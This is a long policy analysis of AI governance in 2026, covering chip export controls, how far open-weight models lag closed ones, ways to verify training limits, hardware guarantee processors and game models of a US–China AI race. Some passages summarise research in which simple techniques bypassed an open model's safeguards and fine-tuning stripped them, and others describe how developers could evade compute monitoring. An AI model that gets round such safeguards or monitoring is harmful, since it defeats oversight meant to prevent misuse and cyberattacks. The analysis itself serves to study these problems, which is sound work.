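Chip limits cannot stop anyone with modest hardware from running a published model, but they can still restrict the training of its successor. If a Chinese company rented 760 H100s, just under the November threshold, and ran each at 40 percent of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, together they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, repeating the training of gpt-oss-120B would take about six months, and a training run 20 times larger would take more than ten years.

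Chip limits can also restrict large-scale use, because serving millions of customers or running thousands of AI agents at once takes many chips. This restriction is easier to avoid than the one on training, because separate copies of a model do not have to communicate. A company could spread them over many unlinked data centres, each below the threshold. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models abroad.

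Compute controls largely cannot prevent small-scale misuse. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The model used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on a widely used web browser, with about $1,000 worth of computing. No plausible chip limit would prevent a purchase of that size.

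A cross-impact judgment concerns which chip rules governments choose, and it is unclear how they react when the rules become less effective. They might drop controls that no longer keep capable models from rivals, or they might tighten them because training and large-scale use are all they can still restrict.

The record contains one apparent example of a model release leading to looser export controls and one of a release leading to tighter controls. DeepSeek published R1, a model that approached the best American systems, in January 2025, and BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and BIS tightened its rules in November. Other causes seem sufficient to explain both decisions. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and allied governments before the first, and attention to chip smuggling and expected pressure from Congress before the second.

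The United States could restrict releases directly but so far has not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The November rule also removed the export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. Published weights clearly make chip controls less effective, but how they affect whether governments keep the controls is contested.

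### How far open-weight models lag

The effect of open-weight releases on the number of leading developers depends partly on how close the released models are to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using a common index of benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's weights came out.

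Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
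|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general capability | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Best open-weight model (GLM-5.3), cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
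| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, or developers can tune their models to them, so private questions better measure how a model handles something new. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The best open-weight models are therefore probably more than two or three months behind the best models that exist.

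The gap did not narrow steadily in Raschka's figures either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The gap in benchmark scores was much larger in 2023 than at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis gave Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four benchmarks, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o at the end of 2024.

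Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost exactly at a three-month cut-off for "leading". On Raschka's measure, Moonshot counted as a leading developer from 4 November until about 1 December, then no longer did, although its model had not changed.

### From open release to the number of leading developers

Published weights give many more people a model close to the frontier, but not the ability to build the next one. A company that downloads and adapts Moonshot's Kimi can quickly offer a competitive product. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the company would fall behind within months unless it could train a successor itself.

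Open-weight releases may still help some companies become developers. Foster argues that even partly open models let outsiders learn the technology and possibly catch up, despite the leaders' enormous spending. Lovén (2026), however, argues in the opinion article *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that the market for the most capable models tends to concentrate because it requires capital, data and talent. Lovén thinks open weights are not enough to counter this, since training compute remains the main constraint and power returns to whoever owns the chips.

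Open-weight releases could even reduce the number of leading developers. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one in September 2026 and cost 60 percent as much. A company with a leading model can still charge more for it, but one that sells a slightly worse closed model has to compete with cheaper open models that customers can run themselves, and may struggle to pay for its next training run. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from Interconnects, likewise treats long-term competition between open and closed models as more about economics than ability.

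Mozilla's ranking is compatible with such a squeeze. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. But the ranking would look the same if companies that fell behind released their models openly because they couldn't charge much for them.

On balance, open-weight releases seem to weakly promote "many" when the cut-off is a year, because more companies can stay within a year of the frontier by building on others' work. With a cut-off of three months, the direction of the effect is contested.

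### From the number of leading developers to open release

Having more developers near the frontier also makes the release of near-frontier weights more likely, because only one developer has to publish them. Suppose each developer has a 20 percent chance of publishing during some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, with five developers, and 89 percent with ten. In practice the decisions are not independent. Once one strong model is free, a second company loses less by publishing a similar one, and a company that has been charging for access may have little left to protect.

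Whether a developer releases its model weights should depend on its position relative to competitors as well as on the number of developers. Leaders can charge for a model that nobody else can match, while developers a few months behind may gain more from the users and goodwill that an open release brings. Mozilla's ranking, which has closed models at the top and open ones below, is consistent with this.

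The November decisions fit it less well. According to the Korean post, Qwen4-Max led on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. Alibaba therefore withheld the weights of a model that was mostly behind the frontier, while Moonshot released the weights of one that was unusually close to it. A company's other businesses, such as a cloud service, may influence the decision more than its distance from the leader. Still, at least one company is more likely to have a reason to publish when more than one kind of company is near the frontier. "Many" probably promotes "released", and this is the least disputed of the six influences, although there is little direct evidence for it.

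### Chip controls and the number of leading developers

Chip controls immediately hinder Chinese developers, but they also reward anyone who builds a supply chain beyond the reach of American export rules. The first effect is easier to observe. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. Controls do not explain all of that difference. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by ABC News, and the agency expected another 75 percent increase in 2026. Few companies anywhere could match that spending, even with unlimited access to chips.

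The November rule raises the barrier further. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule appeared. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related data centres. The rule may also favour large American companies in the five newly restricted countries, because chips for US-headquartered companies there do not need the new licence if the exporter files reports.

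The incentive to build an alternative takes longer to have an effect. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (2026), the investment analyst Robert Castellano argues that the controls may be helping Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon in a way that subsidies could not. His estimate of the market, written for investors, does not show that these companies can make enough good chips to fill it. BIS has also tried to slow the development of this alternative. Its November rule narrows the ways a factory can show that a chip is not restricted, which makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in other countries.

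A Chinese model 64 days behind the frontier shows that the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind, but it does not prove that the controls have failed. Those developers also used smuggled and rented chips, so their success is weak evidence of what they could do under tighter enforcement. It also does not show how close they would be without any controls. Unilateral controls probably promote "few" for the next few years but may later promote "many" if Chinese chipmakers succeed, so an analyst would have to decide which period the judgment covers.

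The number of leading developers may also affect compute controls, though this is contested, and which countries the developers are in probably matters more. A small group of leaders in one country gives its government an advantage worth protecting. If a foreign company joins them, the government may conclude that controls are urgent or that they are pointless. Kimi's release in November 2026 did not test this, because BIS filed its new rule 12 days later, too soon to have prepared a major regulation in response.

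### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, argues that restricting access to open models can undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Most countries cannot train advanced models because they lack the chips. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors used for AI. Published weights let countries that cannot train advanced models adapt a capable one on hardware they already have. If governments restrict these weights without providing an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unauthorised tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can oversee what they do.

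Gomes adds that restricting weights does not address one of the main dangers, which is that further training can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers have shown that as few as ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, can weaken the safeguards of a closed model if its provider lets customers fine-tune it. Gomes would therefore keep weights widely available and move the safeguards into the hardware. Chips would be able to prove what they are running, and work without such proof would have access to only limited computing power. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would support the system.

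The evidence for displacement comes largely from restrictions other than withholding weights. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These findings make evasion plausible, but they do not measure what happens when a developer or government withholds weights. The fine-tuning argument also has a gap, because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and close an account, which a developer cannot do once it has published its weights.

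The strongest reply is that even a temporary restriction can be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model with similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

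On this view, Gomes is partly right. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the capability from spreading, because a company in another country published it. But the restraint gave defenders a head start of some months, and the value of such a delay depends on how much they can repair in that time.

Gomes's alternative faces a more serious difficulty. Chips that prove what they are running may be able to detect a large training run, but an attack that costs $1,000 can run on a few older chips without this feature. Gomes recognises that existing hardware complicates the transition, but the problem goes further, because the small-scale uses that escape chip controls would also be the hardest for hardware safeguards to catch. For those uses, the timing of a release may be the only thing anyone can still control. For large-scale uses, Gomes's proposal could let governments tolerate more openness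 than they otherwise would.

### Few cases and no comparison group

Between 4 November and 1 December 2026, Moonshot published its best model, Alibaba withheld its own, the United States tightened its chip rules and Amazon published Ergo. Chinese chip production, model prices and training methods were also changing. Because so much changed at once, the order of events is weak evidence of which one led to which.

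It is hard to isolate the effect of chip controls on Chinese companies' release policies because there are no otherwise similar companies without the controls. American developers are a poor comparison because they have more capital and different customers. Comparing Chinese companies with one another is better, since they face the same export rules, but only a handful are near the frontier and they differ in almost everything else. If two of them changed their release policies, an apparent pattern could reverse.

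The deadline of 17 February 2027 offers a somewhat better test. If a shortage of chips pushes developers towards open release, those that relied on computing power rented abroad should publish more of their best models after that date, while those with their own large data centres should change less. This comparison could still mislead, because developers have known about the deadline since November and may change their plans before it arrives, and BIS could still grant some of them licences.

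## What international agreements need from the other three, and what they change

Between May and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither accepted a legal limit on developing or releasing AI. Whether they ever do depends partly on whether anyone could verify compliance, which in turn depends on chips, published weights and the number of developers to monitor.

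### What states have agreed and what companies have promised

The US–Chinese dialogue took months to become a joint undertaking. After a summit in Beijing in May, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date. The United States had not done the same when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according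 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The understanding on military AI goes further than the dialogue because it concerns what each country will do, not only what they will discuss. Bessent said on 20 November that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This makes it easier to defend "voluntary" as a description of the current state of agreement than it was with the dialogue alone. But the details come from one side, and Bessent's account does not specify what counts as a major operation or how either country would detect a violation.

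Wider international undertakings restrain states even less. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the risks of advanced AI but set no limits on it. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it, but neither can impose obligations on states.

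The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is between companies and one government, so it is not an international agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would make it American law for American companies and would not change the agreement descriptor.

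The accord could make compliance with a treaty easier to verify, since auditors who already know the American developers' data centres could report to an international body. But a government that accepts domestic oversight may still not want international oversight. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

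### How inspectors could check a limit on training

The computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Inspectors can therefore check compliance with a limit on computation either by counting chips, which shows what someone could have trained, or by finding out what the chips did. Counting is much easier, but it is enough only when the permitted clusters are small.

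Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s uninspected. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about five years to perform the 10^24 operations at which the treaty's ban begins, so inspectors don't need to monitor how they are used. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a set size. It mentions two thresholds that regulatory proposals often cite, 10^25 operations for a run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that speed is about 100,000 H100s and could perform 10^25 operations in three days, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from its size about whether its owner had complied with the limit on training runs.

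Checking compliance would start at the chip factories. Fewer than two dozen facilities made chips of the relevant generations in 2023 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). An international body could give each advanced chip an identity as it leaves the factory and record its owner and location until it is destroyed. Satellite images and electricity data would help show whether a country was running an undeclared factory.

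The registry is necessary even if inspectors visit every large data centre, because an evader could spread a training run over many small ones. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if they lost no efficiency by working apart. They would lose some, but developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise as training. With a registry, inspectors could notice that the 1,600 chips were unaccounted for.

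Chips can move after registration, so the next step is to confirm where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A cheat who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

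Inspectors would also look for undeclared data centres. Large clusters draw a lot of power and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. But climate modelling and other scientific computing also draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often inspectors monitoring power use would mistake them for AI training.

Inspectors can easily count the chips in a declared data centre, but finding out what the chips were used for is harder. Software can distinguish training from other work by power use, network traffic and chip activity. One set of classifiers was right 95 percent of the time across ten kinds of model, though the operators were not trying to disguise their work. If inspectors used these classifiers on 1,000 jobs, 20 of which were training runs, and the classifiers were equally accurate on both kinds of job, they would catch 19 of the training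 runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs as training.

A developer could offer stronger evidence by keeping a record of the training run. At intervals it would save the model's weights, note which data came next, and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved version so that it could not rewrite the record later. Inspectors could then pick a stretch of the run, repeat it from one saved version, and check whether they arrived at the next. Since the weights are valuable secrets, they might have to do this on a cluster that both sides trust. Nobody has yet shown that such protocols are secure against a determined cheater.

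### Chips that report on themselves

The remaining option is to build inspection into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could sign statements about the chip's work and combine them with statements from other chips. A government could then prove that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the keys needed to produce valid signatures.

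The same processor could also enforce rules. It might stop a run that exceeds a limit, or shut down the chip unless its owner installed a software update every three months. Depending on the design, the chip's owner or a quorum of states could change the rules.

In some cases, no chip could establish what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of someone searching software for vulnerabilities, who would run the same computation whether they meant to repair the vulnerabilities or exploit them. The method therefore suits limits on how much computation goes into a model better than limits on what people do with one.

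How secure the enclosure has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari argues that companies would mostly try to bypass the software, which existing security features can make difficult. A state could take apart individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but not practically thousands of them. The greater danger is that a state plants a flaw in the design or at the factory, which could compromise a whole production run. Ansari thinks the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence, since no design can rule it out.

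### Which of these methods are ready

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at two levels of readiness because a simple version exists but a version that could withstand a hostile state does not.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Inspecting data centres; coarse monitoring of power use; cloud companies' usage records; recognising training where the operator cooperates; analysing trade data; export controls; licensing based on developers' own reports |
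| Near term | Chip registries; software location checks; identity checks on cloud customers; recognising training that an operator tries to hide; signed reports from the security features of existing chips |
| Needs research and development | Counters on chips that record total computation; proofs of how a model was trained; guarantee processors; off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; limits on networking built into chips |

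Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. On-chip counters and similar devices might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari estimates that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view, the few countries that now dominate chipmaking might no longer be able to impose such devices on everyone.

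These dates are less certain than they look. Ansari alone assigned the ratings, using published work rather than an expert panel. The development times come from an earlier study led by Onni Aarne, who also co-wrote the proposal for guarantee processors, so the schedule comes partly from advocates of the technology. Development could also take less time than estimated, since Petrie and colleagues expect AI systems to write and test much of the verification software.

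The conclusion also applies less to some treaties than to others. On-site inspection, which Ansari considers among the most suitable mechanisms for a treaty, is ready now. The missing hardware would mainly add privacy by letting inspectors confirm compliance without seeing weights, data or military work. States willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres could have a cruder treaty much sooner. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods might make their own unnecessary if the main states trusted one another enough.

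Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to the facilities that hold it. Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in ways that help inspectors. They have civilian and military uses, they are expensive, they can be counted, and few places make them. But chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect, and the nuclear system took decades to build. The comparison fails most clearly for model weights, because someone who obtains them can make as many copies as they like, which is impossible with stolen plutonium.

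### Whether verified controls come before a treaty or after it

Verified controls by definition need at least a voluntary agreement, but the tools for checking them can be developed without one. Petrie and colleagues describe a scenario in which most of the tools come first, for reasons unrelated to any treaty. Companies want chips that keep their models secret, and the security features that do this can also report what a chip is running. The United States then requires these features in foreign data centres as a condition of exporting chips to them. Later, perhaps after a serious incident, governments extend the same system to one another's data centres. The system is imperfect because nobody supervised the chips' production, but governments accept this, and an international body begins to examine the designs and take sample chips apart. A jointly approved design then replaces the early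 ones.

On this path, unilateral controls produce the technology, a treaty turns it into a shared system, and the treaty's members then improve it. Petrie and colleagues were counting on the Diffusion Rule for one of these steps, but the United States abandoned the rule, which would have required strict security in some foreign data centres from 2026. The new rule on remote access could create some of the same demand, since a data centre that can prove who is using its chips might find it easier to get a licence or to show that it doesn't need one.

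A binding agreement strongly promotes verified controls. States that have accepted a limit on training have a reason to check whether the others are keeping to it, and they have a forum for arranging inspections.

Verified controls probably make a binding agreement more likely, but the effect is weaker. Petrie and colleagues argue that major states are reluctant to restrict their own AI industries without assurance that their competitors are doing the same, and checks would provide that assurance. But checks would only help persuade governments that object because they fear others would cheat. Trump objected in November to the restriction itself, and even perfect inspection would not address that objection.

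### Whether export controls are leverage

A government that denies chips to a rival could offer access to them in return for an agreement. This can work only if the rival wants the chips and believes it would receive them if it agreed.

The first condition may not hold. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, but Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne. An offer of more H200s would then be worth little. Bessent also thought the Chinese alternative was probably many years behind. If so, chips better than the H200 should still be valuable to China, but Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on those.

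This kind of leverage also tends to shrink as the rival builds its own chip industry. Ansari cites a game model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire for this reason, while very lax ones are easy to evade. If China had its own advanced chip industry, it would have less need for an agreement that restored its access. Any registry would also be incomplete unless China opened its factories to inspectors.

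The events of November 2026 are mild evidence that export controls don't make all agreement impossible. The United States restricted remote access to chips on Monday 16 November, Trump and Xi met on Thursday, and Bessent announced the understanding on military AI on Friday. But that understanding required little of either side. A limit on training would require more trust, because each side would have to open its most secret facilities to the other, and a government that had just lost access to rented chips might well suspect that inspections were another way to hold it back. Trust matters even more for chips with off-switches, which would allow a kind of control that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not have over a country's reactors. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States,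 power over everyone else's infrastructure.

So unilateral controls seem to make "voluntary" agreements slightly more likely, by giving the two countries something to manage. Their effect on "binding" agreements is contested, because they could be a bargaining chip or an obstacle. There is no recorded case of either government trying to trade them for a limit on AI.

A binding agreement that included China would remove much of the reason for the United States to deny it chips. It would not end export controls altogether. Al Ramiah and colleagues include them among the tools of their regime, presumably to keep chips from countries that stay out. The same world could then have verified controls among members and denial towards everyone else, and an analyst would have to choose which the descriptor records. Since the descriptors mostly concern the main AI powers, "verified" seems the better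 choice.

### What published weights do to a limit

A limit on training cannot affect a model that is already public. It is harder to determine whether people could use published weights to get around the limit without breaking it.

To some extent they could. According to estimates that Ansari cites, adapting a trained model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it. For gpt-oss-120B, 1 percent is 5 × 10^22 operations. The draft treaty would monitor a run of that size but allow it. A developer could avoid the monitoring by doing the work on 16 H100s, which need no inspection, in about three months. Developers can also get better results from a finished model without further training by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

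Adapting a model mostly draws out or redirects abilities it already has, and nobody has shown that it can substitute indefinitely for larger training runs. Published weights therefore do not make a training limit unenforceable, but they do raise the level of capability available to everyone, however well the limit works. They also move the problem from training to use, where chip-based controls help least.

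Model releases could make states more or less likely to reach an agreement. If dangerous models are already public, a limit on training looks less worthwhile, but governments might also hurry to impose one before the next release. In November, Bessent mentioned "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and concluded that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. These are one official's remarks on one occasion, but they suggest that a rival's releases can promote competition at least as readily as restraint.

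A binding agreement's effect on releases depends on its terms. A treaty that limited only training would tend to keep near-frontier weights "released". If nobody could train a better model, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models would stay as it is now while the treaty lasted.

A treaty that relied on guarantee processors could instead rule out new open frontier models, if states required controlled deployment for every frontier model. Under controlled deployment, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, a model leaves the chips that trained it only in encrypted form and runs only on other approved chips. A developer could still offer the model to customers in other countries, and they could use it in private, but nobody could download the weights and run them on ordinary hardware. Open models published earlier would stay available but fall behind over the years.

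### Whether few developers make agreement easier, and whether agreement keeps them few

Five developers would be easier to inspect than fifty, and negotiators would have fewer interests to reconcile. The White House accord shows how easy agreement can be when the few developers are in one country, since six companies and one president could agree at a single meeting. But none of the Chinese companies that publish near-frontier models signed it. For an international agreement, the number of countries with leading developers probably matters more than the number of developers, although the two usually rise together.

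Having few leading developers can also make an agreement less attractive to the country where they are based. By a three-month cut-off, all or nearly all of the leading developers are American. The Straits Times reported that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China, which is behind, called for more coordination. This is consistent with countries being less willing to accept limits when they are ahead, but Trump has opposed regulation in general, so the American lead may not be the reason. Having few leading developers probably makes a binding agreement easier to operate, but it may not make one more likely.

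The reverse influence depends mainly on where a training limit falls relative to the models that exist.

If the limit is below the frontier, as 10^24 operations would be, the present leaders keep their models, and a newcomer could legally match them only by getting the same capability from less computation or by using someone's published weights. A binding agreement of this kind makes "few" more likely without anyone having to grant the leaders a privilege.

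If the limit is above the frontier, the leaders eventually reach it and have to stop, while developers behind them can continue until they catch up. After some years, many developers might be within three months of the best, or within whatever gap the cut-off allows. The agreement then makes "many" more likely, at least among developers who can afford the permitted training runs.

Licensing changes this again. Under the system that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, only authorised operators could run clusters above the threshold. If the authorities licensed a handful of companies to do larger training runs, those companies would increase their lead over the rest. Ansari warns that established companies might capture such a system and use it to exclude competitors, academics and open-source developers. A government could instead award licences by open competition or give them to public laboratories.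 But each additional licensee is another site to inspect, so enforcement officials would have a reason to prefer few.

All of these effects weaken as training becomes more efficient, because developers can then build increasingly capable models within a fixed limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a new model matches earlier ones with less computation. Each reduction would put more developers' existing models above the limit, which would tend to protect those developers.

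### Three designs for a binding agreement

The three proposals share a concern with computation but differ in almost everything that matters for the other descriptors.

| | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Hardware guarantees (Petrie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing chips, with every cluster above 16 H100s in an inspected facility | A worldwide registry, export controls and limits on production, with hardware caps on computation | Chips in sealed enclosures with guarantee processors, fitted to existing hardware where possible, and factories under international supervision |
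| Open weights | Existing models stay in use | "Model locking" would restrict where models can run | Frontier models could be confined to approved chips |
| Permitted developers | Nobody may train above 10^24 operations | Only authorised operators may run clusters above a threshold | Anyone who follows the rules, unless states require joint approval of large runs |

The first two are not independent evidence, because Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty. If both rely on a chip registry, that is partly because one group of researchers recommended it.

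The proposals may conflict over chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit how many advanced chips factories make, to reduce the computing power available for dangerous training runs. This limit would hinder guarantee processors less if they can be added to existing hardware. Petrie and colleagues want designs that fit existing chips and servers, and suggest studying whether a software update could turn a processor already inside them into a guarantee processor. If neither approach proved secure enough for rival states to trust, the system would have to wait for new chips, and a general limit on production would slow the replacement of old ones. States could instead limit only chips without guarantee processors, but that would allow the growth in computing power that the limit was meant to prevent.

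Researchers also disagree about what an agreement is for. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress for decades, and they see further training at the frontier as the danger. Petrie and colleagues expect extremely powerful systems to become common eventually, running on secure chips that keep them under agreed rules. A government that signed the draft treaty would give up the frontier models that the secure chips are meant to make safe.

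Some of the differences disappear if states adopt the designs in sequence. They could begin with inspections and a registry, which need no new chips, and add guarantee processors as they became available. Petrie and colleagues recommend inspections and conventional intelligence alongside their hardware. But this sequence would not settle the question of open weights. Under the draft treaty, a binding agreement can coexist with released weights, whereas a system of controlled deployment would prevent the open release of any new frontier model. An expert scoring the influence of "binding" on "released" could therefore defend either zero or −3 if the question did not specify the treaty.

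## What game models and role-played exercises find

An agreement on AI lasts only as long as its parties prefer keeping it to breaking it. An outcome is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by changing its own choice alone. This is also true of a consistent combination. A game model uses payoffs, which are numbers for how much each party values each outcome. It can show which outcomes are stable under those payoffs, but not that real governments have them. Role-played exercises show what people do when they act as governments and companies in a designed scenario. Neither method can measure how often an outcome would occur in the world.

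### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper, by three researchers at the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses to restrain itself or to race, which means developing faster by doing less to reduce risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one reaches AGI first.

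Reaching AGI first is worth A to a country, and coming second is worth B. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the harm from disasters such as misuse or loss of control. A country that restrains itself while its rival races has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. If both race or both restrain themselves, their chances are equal.

Abraham and colleagues leave these quantities as letters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2, c is 1 and x is 25 percent. A country that races alone then gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. Each cell below gives the first country's payoff and then the second's:

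| | Second country restrains | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| **First country restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **First country races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by racing, whether the other restrains itself (7 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3). So both race and get 5, although both would have got 6 by restraining themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises in the model whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from a head start, is greater than c. In the example, that gain is 2.

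If the danger is greater (c = 3), a country that races alone gets only 5, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival is racing gets 3 by racing too and 1 by holding back.

Mutual racing is stable in this model however large the danger is. Once one country races, both suffer the full harm c, so the other can't reduce it by holding back but can improve its chance of being first by racing too. Greater fear of AI can therefore make an agreement last without producing one, because both countries have to change course together. Since mutual racing and an agreement can both be stable, "none" and "binding" might each belong to a consistent combination in a cross-impact matrix.

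### How the chance of catching a cheat changes the result

The model has no term for the chance of detecting cheating, but one is easy to add. Suppose the two countries in the first example have agreed to restrain themselves, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats undetected gets 7. If the other country detects the cheating early enough to remove the head start, both race and the cheater gets 5.

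| Chance of detection | Expected payoff from cheating | Payoff from keeping the agreement | Is mutual restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 6 | No |
| 25% | 6.5 | 6 | No |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | Yes, just |
| 75% | 5.5 | 6 | Yes |
| 100% | 5 | 6 | Yes |

More generally, mutual restraint is stable if the chance of detection is at least 1 − c/G, where G is the expected gain from a head start. The less dangerous a country thinks the race is (the lower its c), the better the inspections have to be. If G is 2, a country that puts c at 0.5 must face a 75 percent chance of detection, and one that puts it at 0.1 must face a 95 percent chance. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger. If they don't, the facilities of the country that worries less need better inspections.

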